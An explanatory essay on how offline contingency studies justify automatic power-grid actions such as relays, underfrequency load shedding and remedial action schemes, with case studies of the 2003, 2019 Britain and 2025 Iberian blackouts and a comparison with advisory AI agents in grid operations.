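# Offline contingency studies as the warrant for automatic grid actions, and whether general-purpose AI can have a comparable one

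## What automatic grid actions do and why they are justified in advance

A contingency study is a computer simulation of how a power grid responds to a contingency, the unexpected loss of a component such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers run these studies offline, meaning before the event and away from the equipment that runs the grid. People use many of the results to make decisions, such as how much power to send down a line. But grids also contain equipment that disconnects lines, power stations and sometimes whole neighbourhoods without anyone approving the action at the time. Utilities and regulators accept this largely because engineers have worked out beforehand when the equipment will act and what the grid will do next.

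That makes the grid a useful case for anyone who has to judge whether an AI system may act alone. Developers now give large language models tools that change things in the world, and a common safeguard is to have a person approve the important steps. An automatic switch in a substation acts without that approval, and studies done beforehand justify its action instead. It is far from clear that anyone could compile comparable studies for a general-purpose AI, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will face.

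### Frequency, voltage and the time available

Wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match load (everything that draws power, plus losses) from moment to moment. On an alternating-current grid, a mismatch changes the frequency, which is the number of cycles the current completes each second (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe and most of the rest of the world). The large generators on one connected grid turn in step, and the frequency follows their speed. When load exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

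Just after a loss of generation, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly f₀ × ΔP / 2H, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing generation as a fraction of the capacity still running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply that capacity. With H at 4 seconds and a tenth of the generation missing, a 60-hertz grid loses 0.75 hertz per second and passes 59.5 hertz in about two-thirds of a second. Reserves and turbine controls respond within seconds and usually stop the fall. If the shortfall is too large for them, the frequency keeps dropping toward around 57 or 58 hertz, where power stations disconnect to protect their turbines and so make the shortfall bigger.

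Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place, and operators typically keep it within about five percent of its intended value. A short circuit lowers it immediately. A nearby generator can then deliver little of its power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so the generator speeds up and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid after a few tenths of a second.

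Some disturbances are slower. An overloaded line often takes minutes to heat up and sag, and an operator can use that time to shift generation elsewhere. But the operator has to notice an alarm, work out what it means, choose a response and send it, which nobody can do in a tenth of a second, or reliably in five seconds.

### Three kinds of automation

A relay measures local quantities, such as current and voltage, and opens a breaker when they meet a set condition. Suppose a storm blows a branch against a power line. Current surges through the branch to the ground, the relay detects the surge, and the breaker cuts off the line. On a high-voltage line, this usually happens within about a tenth of a second. Many breakers close again shortly afterwards. If the branch has fallen clear by then, people nearby notice only that the lights blinked.

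Underfrequency load shedding disconnects some customers in steps as the grid's frequency falls through set levels, so that the rest keep their supply. On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike in Britain coincided with the loss of an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators. The frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and the first step disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The rest of the country stayed connected, and the distribution companies restored power to the disconnected customers within the hour.

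A remedial action scheme (RAS) takes a planned action to keep the wider grid secure. For example, a hydroelectric plant with six 250-megawatt units might send its 1,500 megawatts to a distant city over two parallel lines. Either line alone can carry 1,100 megawatts before the plant starts to fall out of step with the grid. Most grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component, so without automation the plant could never send more than 1,100 megawatts. A RAS lets it send all 1,500 because, when one line opens, the scheme trips two of the six units within a fraction of a second, leaving 1,000 megawatts on the other line. Operators arm (enable) the scheme only when the flow is above 1,100 megawatts, since below that level the loss of a line needs no response.

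The RAS in this example is an event-based scheme, triggered when a particular line opens. Underfrequency load shedding is a response-based scheme, which acts on a measured quantity whatever the cause. The load shedding could work without anyone having predicted the British combination of losses, but its designers did have to decide how large a shortfall it should cover.

### Two ways to be wrong

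An automatic system can fail to act when it should. It can also act when it shouldn't, which engineers call inadvertent operation. If the system at the hydroelectric plant failed to act, the grid could lose all 1,500 megawatts. If it operated inadvertently, the grid would lose 500 megawatts, which is a nuisance on a strong grid and possibly a serious event on a weak one.

An unneeded action can do more damage than a failure to act. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio opened the Sammis–Star transmission line, which had no short circuit on it. The line was badly overloaded and its voltage was low, and the relay's settings did not distinguish that condition from a distant short circuit. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout identified this trip as the start of the uncontrolled cascade. About seven minutes later, some 50 million people were without power.

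Reducing the risk that a relay fails to act tends to increase the risk that it trips by mistake, and vice versa. If a line has two relays, each might fail on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it should act. If either relay can open the breaker and their failures are independent, both fail on about one in a million of those occasions, but false trips roughly double because either relay can also open the breaker by mistake. If both relays must agree, false trips become rare, but failures to act rise to about two in 1,000. No setting eliminates both errors, and switching the automation off does not help, because inaction also has consequences when a grid is failing.

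### The warrant and its five parts

The case for letting such a system act has to be made before anyone switches it on. Here, "warrant" means the evidence available beforehand that justifies letting a system act without human approval at the time. People still approve the action, but they do so months or years in advance, for a whole class of occasions at once.

A warrant for a grid scheme has five parts, and the hydroelectric plant can illustrate each.

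1. A list of conditions. Engineers write down the contingencies the scheme must handle and the operating points at which they might occur. An operating point is the state of the grid at one moment: demand, generation, flows, voltages and equipment in service. Here the list would include the loss of either line, at flows from 1,100 to 1,500 megawatts, in high and low demand, with various neighbouring lines out for maintenance.
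2. A model of the grid. This is a set of equations and data for the generators, lines, loads and controls, detailed enough to calculate how they move after a disturbance.
3. A predicted outcome. Engineers simulate each listed condition with the scheme acting and compare the result with the grid's limits. Do the four remaining units stay in step? Do voltages recover, and can the rest of the grid absorb the loss of 500 megawatts?
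4. An analysis of the scheme's own failures. They repeat the exercise with the scheme failing to act, acting late, tripping the wrong number of units, or operating when both lines are healthy.
5. A review. Engineers other than the designers check the work, which in North America mandatory reliability standards require before a new RAS enters service.

The first three parts together state that, for every contingency c on the list and every operating point x in the studied range, M(x, c, a) lies within limits, where a is the scheme's action and M is the model's prediction of what follows. The warrant is therefore conditional on the studied cases and on the model's accuracy. Suppose nobody studied the plant with a certain neighbouring line out of service. If one of the plant's own lines opens during that outage, the scheme will still trip two units, but nobody has calculated whether two are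 enough. And if the real generators swing more widely than the modelled ones, the prediction may be wrong even for a listed contingency.

Within those conditions the warrant is strong, and much of its strength comes from the term a. A conventional scheme has fixed logic, so working equipment takes the same action whenever the measurements and settings are the same. Engineers therefore know what the scheme will do and can concentrate on predicting how the grid will respond. With a general-purpose AI, they would have to predict both the AI's action and the grid's response.

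### What grid operators use general-purpose AI for

General-purpose AI means a model, usually a large language model, that accepts open-ended inputs and can be given many tasks and tools. Utilities also use narrower machine learning, which turns a fixed set of measurements into one kind of output, such as a demand forecast. Published accounts often don't distinguish between the two. According to T&D World's *Deloitte*, a report on the consultancy's April 2026 survey of 60 investor-owned US utilities, the most mature uses of AI were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. Each of these could involve either kind. New York's regulator has started to separate them. Utilities there must now report twice a year on how they use AI and whether the models are classical machine learning or generative, according to The News International's *New York now requires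 utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

In late 2026 the general-purpose systems that operators and researchers described in any detail were advisory. The fullest account of one in daily use, Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, comes from a vendor. At the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, it describes language-model agents that check more than 500 next-day requests to take equipment out of service in under eight minutes each night. Some of these agents start work without a prompt, but they produce analysis and alerts, and staff make the final decisions. Latitude Media's independent report on the 2025 trial, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, also described recommendations to operators. The industry research institute EPRI (2026) has shown one tool that explains control-room alarms and another, Raphson, that runs grid studies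 after an engineer approves the scope, with the engineer reviewing the results. Raphson's agents include one for contingency analysis and one for relay studies, so general-purpose AI may help to produce a relay's warrant well before it has a warrant of its own. None of these accounts describes a model opening a breaker or tripping a generator on its own authority. Verdantix's *Market Insight* calls adoption in real-time autonomous control "limited", so there may be exceptions that no public inventory would yet show. Record-keeping is one obstacle to going further. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

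## Listing the conditions an automatic action must handle

Planners in North America start their list of contingencies from a mandatory grid standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, which engineers usually call TPL-001. Written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), it sets out the kinds of event that planners must consider each year. The current version took effect in July 2023 and sorts events into eight categories. In the table, "other customers" means those whose supply the event itself did not interrupt.

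| Category | What the planner simulates | May the plan rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The normal grid, with nothing lost | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, voltage-control device or pole of a direct-current line | Generally no |
| P2 | A line section that opens without a short circuit, or a short circuit inside a substation | Depends on the voltage and equipment |
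| P3 | Loss of a generator, time to adjust the grid, then a P1 loss | Generally no |
| P4 | A short circuit, and a breaker that sticks when it should open | Depends on the voltage and equipment |
| P5 | A short circuit, and failure of a relay component that has no backup | Depends on the voltage |
| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar component, time to adjust, then another such loss | Yes |
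| P7 | Loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

After any of these events the grid must remain stable, without a cascade in which one trip causes the next.

The categories reflect assumptions about which losses happen together. One storm can bring down two circuits that share towers. If a breaker sticks during a short circuit, breakers further away have to open, which disconnects several healthy components. When two losses have no common cause, planners using the standard assume that operators have time between them to adjust the grid. Extreme events include two unrelated losses without that pause, the loss of a whole substation or power station, and wider disasters such as a failed gas pipeline, a wildfire, a hurricane or a successful cyber attack. Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be worst, but if a simulation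 shows a cascade, they only have to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

When a P1 to P7 event takes the simulated grid outside its limits, planners need a remedy, and the standard lists remedial action schemes as one example. The conditions a scheme must handle therefore tend to come from the study that showed a need for it. At the hydroelectric plant in the earlier example, the loss of one line is a P1 event, and tripping two of the six units is a sufficient remedy. If both lines hang from the same towers, the loss of both is a P7 event. Tripping two units doesn't solve that problem, because no line is left to carry the output of the other four.

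Planners must also choose the operating points at which each event occurs. For the part of the study that checks flows and voltages after the grid has settled, NERC requires them to study peak demand in two of the next five years and lighter demand in one. Each of these three cases needs at least one variation that stresses the grid, such as a change in demand or in the pattern of generation. That makes about six operating points, plus cases for selected maintenance outages. These are a small sample of the states the grid will pass through. A year has 8,760 hours, and 20 nearby lines, each in service or out, give about a million combinations alone.

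Experience adds conditions to the list. NERC opened *Project 2023-07 Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* because the existing standards had a gap for extreme heat and cold, and FERC (2025), the US federal energy regulator, approved a separate standard to fill it. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect through power electronics prompted a revision of TPL-001. The deadline for filing the revision is 4 November 2026, according to NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies*, and industry voters approved the new text in May, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

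### Why nobody studies every combination

Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and a computer needs one second to study each case. Studying the loss of every single component takes under three hours. There are about 50 million ways of losing two components together (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), which take about 19 months to study, and about 167 billion ways of losing three, which take about 5,300 years.

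For a single operating point, a thousand computers would finish the pairs in 14 hours and the triples in a little over five years, but the sets of four would still take about 13,000 years.

One second per case is also optimistic. It may be enough to calculate where flows settle after a loss, but simulating how generators and relays behave until then takes longer. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2026) simulated 74 events on a 2,000-node test grid, and each took between one and two and a half minutes to compute, depending on the relay settings. At one minute per case, the 50 million pairs would take 95 years.

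### How engineers shorten the list

Engineers leave most pairs off the list because they judge them too unlikely. Suppose each component fails at random once in ten years, and operators need half an hour to readjust the grid after a loss. Any particular pair will fail within half an hour of each other only about once in 900,000 years, but with 50 million pairs, this will happen to some pair about once a week. Ignoring pairs is reasonable only if most of them are too far apart to affect each other, and if nearby failures are independent. A storm can make them dependent, and so can a design flaw or wrong setting that two components share.

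Engineers can also screen a long list with a quick approximation and save the full simulation for the cases that look worst. For overloads, a common method estimates the new flow on line A after line B trips as

new flow on A = old flow on A + d × old flow on B,

where d is the share of B's flow that moves to A. If A carries 600 megawatts, B carries 500 and d is 0.4, the estimate is 800 megawatts. If A can carry only 750, the case goes forward for full study. The calculation is fast because engineers work out the values of d once for each network layout. It leaves out voltage, though, so an outage that is dangerous only because of its effect on voltage can pass as harmless.

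Albustami and Taha built a screening method for that kind of danger, in which high voltage makes power stations disconnect. They tried it on 185 events across four test grids and compared the results with full simulations. The method flagged all 55 events that caused further power stations to trip within a second, along with five harmless ones, and ran 9 to 42 times faster than the simulations. These are good results, but the method examines only the events its users list.

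A third approach is to study one severe case and let it stand for milder ones. If tripping two units keeps the hydroelectric plant in step when it is sending 1,500 megawatts, it will presumably do so at 1,300. This approach assumes that the chosen case is the worst in every way that matters, and often it isn't. Losing 500 megawatts of generation lowers the frequency more late at night, when demand is low and fewer generators are running, than at peak demand. High voltage also tends to be a problem when lines are lightly loaded, so a study of the busiest hour may reveal little about it.

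The standard leaves much of this to planners' judgement. They pick the events they expect to have more severe effects and record their reasons, which a reviewer can challenge. They must also ask the planners of neighbouring systems about events there. This was a weak point in the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest. The list can still include only events that somebody has thought of.

### Responding to effects instead of causes

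An event-based scheme needs the list because its logic is a kind of lookup table, and the scheme does nothing when an event isn't in the table.

Response-based schemes don't need a list of causes when many causes have the same effect. The formula for how fast frequency falls includes the size of the shortfall and the energy in the remaining rotors, but not which power stations failed or why. A grid with 100 generators has about 10³⁰ possible sets of failures, but for this purpose engineers can describe nearly all of them by the size of the shortfall, so they can study a range of shortfalls from small to very large.

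The grid handles events that nobody listed with schemes that act on measurements, which makes these schemes an obvious precedent for a general-purpose AI. They work only if the measured quantity contains enough information to choose the right action, and if the action doesn't push some other quantity out of its limits. They also have to wait until the disturbance shows up in their measurements. At the hydroelectric plant, an event-based scheme can trip two units as soon as a breaker opens, while a scheme triggered by generators speeding up would start later and might have to trip more.

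Albustami and Taha suggest schemes that act as soon as a listed event occurs and use a voltage measurement as a backup trigger.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, Britain's load shedding had to respond to two large power stations failing almost together, a combination the rules did not require the system operator to prepare for. The fullest official account is *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the country's energy regulator. The operator was holding reserves for a loss of 1,000 megawatts, because the largest single loss it had to cover that afternoon was a group of generators exporting 969 megawatts.

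At 16:52:33 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Relays cleared the short circuit within 80 milliseconds, as they should, but the disturbance caused about 150 megawatts of small local generators to disconnect. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm then cut its output by 737 megawatts because its voltage controls became unstable, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station tripped, removing another 244 megawatts. In total, Britain lost more than 1,130 megawatts of generation in about a second.

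The frequency now fell fast enough to trigger old protective settings on other small generators, and an estimated 350 to 430 megawatts more disconnected, bringing the loss to around 1,500 megawatts. Reserves still stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz, 25 seconds after the lightning, and the frequency began to recover. About half a minute later, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing 210 megawatts, and roughly 200 megawatts more was lost as the frequency reached 49 hertz. The total loss was then at least 1,990 megawatts, about twice what the operator had prepared for.

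When the frequency dropped below 48.8 hertz, the first stage of load shedding disconnected 892 megawatts of demand. The frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds and reached 50 within five minutes. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, an early commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, suggested that the shedding could be credited with preventing a complete collapse. Nobody can test this directly, but the frequency was still falling when the shedding began.

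The margin was smaller than the outcome suggests. Demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 megawatts, which implies that about 550 megawatts of small generation went offline at the same moment. Ofgem could not fully explain this. The local networks also disconnected about 4 percent of demand instead of the specified 5, mainly because the tolerance in some relays' settings kept them from triggering. Some of the areas they did disconnect contained generators that were supplying reserve power. In each case the scheme measured the right quantity, but the action had less effect than its designers had assumed.

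Ofgem also found that the 1,000-megawatt reserve could have been too small even for an event the rules covered. If both circuits of one double line near the 969-megawatt group had failed, small generators would have disconnected too. The total loss would have been at least 1,600 megawatts, which could have caused a similar blackout. The operator counted such knock-on losses only when it judged the risk unusually high or the extra reserve worth its cost.

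Sometimes the shortfall in generation is too large for load shedding to correct. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire in the Czech Republic took out a 400-kilovolt line, and a couple of minutes later a nearby power source unexpectedly reduced its output. Overloads then cut off part of the country from the rest of the European grid. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, that area had so little generation for its demand that load shedding could not stop the frequency falling, and the area collapsed immediately.

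### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout instead involved voltage, which depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage around it by producing reactive power and lowers that voltage by absorbing reactive power. Long, lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb.

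Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant produced less power, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. If high voltage made the plant disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power and raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, which might then disconnect too.

Earlier that day, operators had dealt with oscillations on the grid by connecting more lines and reducing exports. Both steps worked but tended to raise the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha calculate that this cut alone reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars.

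ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, gives the sequence that followed:

- At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and their frequency dropped.
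- At 12:33:21, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened.

These three disconnections come to 2,010 megawatts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, a trade-press account of the investigators' earlier factual report, put the total above 2,500 megawatts by 12:33:18, probably because it also counted smaller losses. By then the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid had passed 435 kilovolts, the top of Spain's permitted range.

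The Granada disconnection shows why it matters where a relay measures voltage. The generation there had been absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt side of its transformer was 417.9 kilovolts, well within the Spanish limit, so an operator who checked only the main grid would have seen nothing out of range. But the relay that tripped measured the other side of the transformer, where the voltage was higher relative to its normal level.

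Load shedding came late in this sequence. NESO, Britain's system operator, describes the same order in its summary: voltage rose, generators disconnected, frequency fell, and customers lost supply only after that. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that load shedding activated correctly on the transmission grid, but said it lacked the information to judge what happened in local distribution networks.

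Load shedding probably made the overvoltages worse, but it could not have started them, because they were already widespread before the first customers lost supply. Disconnected customers stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that served them carry less current and so absorb less too. ENTSO-E states that load shedding was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature", and its diagram of causes includes a further loss of absorption by loads and generators. Neither the briefing nor its public summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, gives a figure for how much of the voltage rise came from the shedding.

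A simulation by Albustami and Taha gives some idea of the mechanism. They added renewable plants to an artificial 2,000-node grid and gave the equipment standard protective settings. In 57 runs of this grid and its variants, up to four plants tripped but the grid never collapsed. They then made one area more like conditions in Spain, with more renewable generation at a fixed ratio, fewer conventional generators, weaker links to its neighbours and a surplus of reactive power. The only disturbance they imposed was a 708-megawatt fall in renewable output over 48 seconds.

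This time the first plant tripped after about 15 seconds. Fourteen more tripped within the next two seconds, and the area separated from the rest of the grid about four seconds after the first trip. Load shedding then disconnected 6,600 megawatts in half a second. Meanwhile, the voltage at the plants rose to 31 percent above normal. The ten remaining renewable plants tripped, and eight conventional generators tripped on high voltage. When the renewable plants instead adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them tripped.

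The simulated collapse follows the same order as the real one, but Albustami and Taha note four differences. Voltage rose more slowly than in Spain, by about 10 kilovolts in 48 seconds, compared with 16 or 17 at Granada in about a minute. A plant they named after Seville tripped first, and Granada's tripped later. The simulated area had stronger links to its neighbours than Spain and Portugal have, and it lost generation faster once the trips began. They also chose the conditions with the official investigation available to them, so the run is evidence that the proposed mechanism can bring down a large grid, but not that anyone would have predicted the collapse. They report no variation with load shedding switched off, so its share of the final voltage rise is uncertain here too.

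Their screening method flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous before the simulated voltage began to rise. It could do so because they had put that event on its list. Few planners would have had the same reason to include it before the April 2025 blackout, which ENTSO-E describes as the first of its kind in Europe.

Spain and Portugal's grid defence depended on a short list of quantities that its designers expected to matter, whatever the cause of a disturbance. It also relied on the assumption that disconnecting customers would help whenever the frequency fell. On 28 April the frequency fell because the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. ENTSO-E now recommends that Europe's emergency plans take account of fast changes in voltage.

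## Simulating the grid and setting the action

After planners list the contingencies and operating points, engineers simulate each case and choose an automatic action for any that breaks a limit.

### From an operating point to a setting

A study starts from one operating point. Given the demand at each substation, the output of each generator and the equipment in service, a program works out the flow on every line. In the simplest version,

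flow = (voltage angle at one end − voltage angle at the other) / reactance,

where the voltage angle is how far the voltage at a place runs ahead in its cycle, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. Engineers call this a DC power flow, although the grid it describes runs on alternating current. It produces linear equations that a computer solves almost instantly. The full version adds voltage levels and reactive power, and takes longer.

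The engineer then removes the failed component and solves again. This steady-state result shows where flows and voltages would settle, assuming that they settle at all. To check that assumption, the engineer runs a dynamic simulation. It starts from the same operating point, with a short circuit on a line and breakers that open about a tenth of a second later, and moves forward a few milliseconds at a time. At each step the program updates the speed of every generator using

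(2H / f₀) × rate of change of frequency = mechanical power in − electrical power out,

with both powers as fractions of the generator's capacity. Controls, relays and loads have their own equations.

The next step is to compare the simulated results with limits. Lines must stay within their emergency ratings, voltages must stay within their permitted range, generators must stay in step, and any oscillations must die away. The comparison covers only the quantities that somebody has decided to check. Albustami and Taha point out that routine steady-state checks leave out voltages like the one that tripped the relay near Granada.

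If a case fails, engineers try an action, such as tripping one generator, and increase it until the case passes with some margin. The same action then has to pass at the edges of the range: the highest transfer, the lowest demand, a neighbouring line out for maintenance, a slow breaker. To find the transfer level at which operators should arm the scheme, engineers raise the transfer in small steps until one of the contingencies breaks a limit.

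European operators use much the same loop to decide how much power traders may send between regions, according to Malmer, Rolander and colleagues (2025) in *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation*. A scheme can raise that limit, and operators often install one for this reason. Norway's grid operator has more than 100 schemes and Finland's has fewer than ten. Malmer and colleagues estimate that remedial actions, including manual ones, were worth at least 11.5 million euros to Nordic power trading in the last two months of 2024.

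### A load-shedding example

Suppose demand is 100 units and power stations producing 20 of them fail. The remaining stations are running at their full capacity of 80, so the shortfall is 25 percent of that capacity. With H at 4 seconds, the frequency on a 60-hertz grid starts to fall at 0.25 × 60 / 8, or 1.875 hertz per second. It reaches 59.5 hertz in about 0.27 seconds and 58 hertz in about 1.1 seconds. If H is only 2 seconds, because solar farms have replaced many rotating generators, both times halve.

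This calculation leaves out governors, which open turbine valves when the frequency drops, and the many motors that draw less power as they slow down. Both slow the fall in frequency, but not by much in the first half second. The calculation also treats the whole grid as having one frequency and assumes that no more generators trip, which can make it too optimistic.

The design requirement for North America is in NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, which engineers call PRC-006. Planners must simulate shortfalls of up to 25 percent of load. A loss of 25 units out of 100 is a third of the remaining 75, so the frequency falls at 2.5 hertz per second. In the simulation, the frequency must stay above 58 hertz for the first two seconds. The minimum then rises gradually, reaching 59.3 hertz after a minute.

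Real settings are available for the western grid in WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025). WECC oversees reliability there, and one of its plans disconnects load in five steps:

- 5.3 percent at 59.1 hertz
- 5.9 percent at 58.9 hertz
- 6.5 percent at 58.7 hertz
- 6.7 percent at 58.5 hertz
- 6.7 percent at 58.3 hertz

The relay and breaker together may take up to 14 cycles, or 0.233 seconds, to disconnect a step. In the 25 percent case with H at 4 seconds, the frequency reaches 59.1 hertz after 0.36 seconds, but the first customers don't lose supply until 0.59 seconds. By then the frequency has fallen to 58.5 hertz, past the triggers for the second and third steps. The remaining steps stop the fall at 58.18 hertz, which is only just high enough.

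The same arithmetic, still without governors or any response from motors, gives these results:

| Generation lost, as a share of load | H | Initial fall | Lowest frequency | Load disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 s | 1.875 Hz/s | 58.40 Hz | 24.4% |
| 20% | 2 s | 3.75 Hz/s | 57.97 Hz | 31.1% |
| 25% | 4 s | 2.5 Hz/s | 58.18 Hz | 31.1% |
| 25% | 2 s | 5 Hz/s | 57.60 Hz | 31.1% |

In the last row, the frequency falls below 58 hertz after 0.40 seconds and the first breaker opens after 0.41. Disconnecting more customers at each step wouldn't help, because the grid fails the test before anyone loses supply. The designer would have to start at a higher frequency, use faster relays, or find reserves that respond within a few tenths of a second. But a relay that acts instantly may respond to a momentary dip. A regional standard from SERC, which covers the southeastern United States, sets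 a minimum delay of six cycles.

In the second row, the scheme disconnects 31 percent of the load to cover a shortfall of 20 percent, because the frequency passes all five triggers before the early steps have taken effect. The surplus then pushes the frequency up, and generators have to cut their output. PRC-006 therefore also limits the frequency to 61.8 hertz for the first four seconds, falling to 60.7 after half a minute. It also limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at larger generators. That ratio may exceed normal by more than 18 percent for at most two seconds in total, and by more than 10 percent for at most 45. Load shedding tends to raise the voltage, as it probably did in Spain and Portugal, so a scheme could restore the frequency and still fail this part of the test.

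Planners must repeat the dynamic simulation at least every five years. They have to include any larger generator whose own protection would disconnect it early.

WECC ran far more detailed simulations than the ones in the table, and they showed a failure in each of its 2019, 2021 and 2023 assessments. Each time, a simulated 25 percent shortfall took the frequency in part of the western grid below 58 hertz. In the 2023 case, relays in the northern part were set to disconnect only 25.6 percent of the load, although the two plans in use there call for 28 and 31.1 percent.

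Some of this gap may exist only in the model. Loads can get new identifiers from one version of the model to the next, which breaks their link to the relays that should disconnect them. The reviewers found wrong substation loads and relay times too. But some of the gap may be real, because northern utilities check their relays against peak demand, which usually comes in winter, and the simulation used a summer case. WECC decided to correct the simulation first, then add relays to the model if necessary, and raise the required percentages only as a last resort.

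One proposed correction would make part of the generation fail slightly later than the rest. This may be reasonable, because losing a quarter of the supply in a single instant is an extreme test, but it would make the test easier as well as improve the model. WECC expected that seven and a half years would have passed since the last valid assessment by 27 September 2026, the deadline for finishing the work. The plan does not propose switching the relays off in the meantime. *Notice of WECC-0157 Ballot Results* (Crane, 2026) reports that a ballot in April 2026 approved changes to the western version of PRC-006.

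### A remedial action example

Two parallel lines together carry 1,800 megawatts from a power station to a city. Each line has an emergency rating of 1,200 megawatts, the most it can carry for a short time without overheating. If one line opens, all 1,800 megawatts move to the other, so a RAS has to trip at least 600 megawatts of generation. Operators arm it only when the two lines together carry more than 1,200 megawatts.

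An arming table turns this into settings. Here the station has nine 200-megawatt units.

| Flow before the loss | Generation to trip | Units to trip if each runs at 200 MW | Units to trip if all nine share the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1,400 MW | 200 MW | 1 | 2 |
| 1,600 MW | 400 MW | 2 | 3 |
| 1,800 MW | 600 MW | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns differ because tripping a unit removes less power when it is running at part load. At 1,400 megawatts, nine units sharing the output produce about 156 each. Tripping one would leave about 1,244 megawatts on a line rated for 1,200. A table that gave only the number of units would be wrong for some operating points, so the scheme needs to measure each unit's output.

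More measurements generally allow a smaller action. The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming has had several generations of RAS, each monitoring more of the surrounding grid than the last. According to *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, designers have to assume the worst about any condition the scheme doesn't monitor, so the older versions tripped units unnecessarily. With more inputs, engineers could raise the arming levels. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021) describes how engineers later added wind farms to the scheme. They simulated various combinations of coal and wind output and found that tripping some of each helped keep the grid stable.

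Tripping 600 megawatts solves the overload, but engineers still have to check what else it does.

The surviving line carries 1,800 megawatts until the breakers at the power station open. Its relay must not respond to this load as if it were a short circuit, as the relay on the Sammis–Star line did in 2003. The remaining generating units must also stay synchronized.

With 20,000 megawatts of generation still running and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls at about 0.2 hertz per second, and reserves should stop the fall easily. On a smaller grid at night, with 8,000 megawatts running and H at 3 seconds, it falls at 0.75 hertz per second. Unless reserves respond quickly, the frequency reaches 59.3 hertz in under a second, and some western utilities start disconnecting customers at that level.

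Voltage may also fall, because the tripped units no longer support it and the surviving line now carries 1,200 megawatts instead of 900. The line's reactance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, so it absorbs about 78 percent more than before.

Replacement power may overload lines far from the original problem. *Wide Area Special Protection*, a vendor's paper, gives an example from the western grid. When the owners of a power station raised its output, a new study showed that losing two units could overload the lines between California and Oregon and lower the frequency to just under 59.75 hertz. To prevent this, another scheme disconnects 120 megawatts of load when two units trip at the higher output.

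Finally, an emergency rating applies only for a limited time, so operators need a way to bring the flow down to the normal rating before that time runs out.

### How far one setting stretches

Engineers usually run many simulations by hand to choose the action. Rangarajan and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, instead used an optimisation program. The program sets the output of every generator and chooses which ones the RAS will trip, keeping flows within limits both before a line fails and after the scheme acts. Within those limits it looks for the lowest total cost, which includes a penalty of $1,000 for each generator tripped and $5,000 for each megawatt of load disconnected.

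They tried it on a standard test grid with 24 substations and 2,850 megawatts of demand, after cutting most of the line ratings by a fifth to make overloads more likely. When they ran the grid as cheaply as possible and ignored contingencies, each of nine line outages overloaded another line. Six of the nine overloaded the same line, so they designed a scheme to monitor that line. The program selected tripping one 155-megawatt generator as the action.

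Running the grid with this scheme cost 2.9 percent more than the cheapest schedule, while making it secure without automation cost 11.8 percent more. Rangarajan and Roald then simulated cascades by repeatedly removing the most overloaded line. All nine outages led to lost load under the cheapest schedule, but none did under either of the secure schedules.

The next test changed how demand was distributed among substations but kept the total at 2,850 megawatts and the RAS action fixed. When each substation's demand varied by up to about 10 percent, the program found a workable schedule in 68 of 100 random cases, and the scheme failed to stop a cascade in three of those 68. When demand varied by up to about 50 percent, 55 cases had a workable schedule. For the outage that caused the worst overload, the scheme tripped its generator but removed too little power in 16 of those 55 cases. In another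 11, the outage overloaded lines that the scheme did not monitor, so it never acted. The scheme therefore failed in 27 of the 55 cases, even though total demand was the same as in the case it was designed for.

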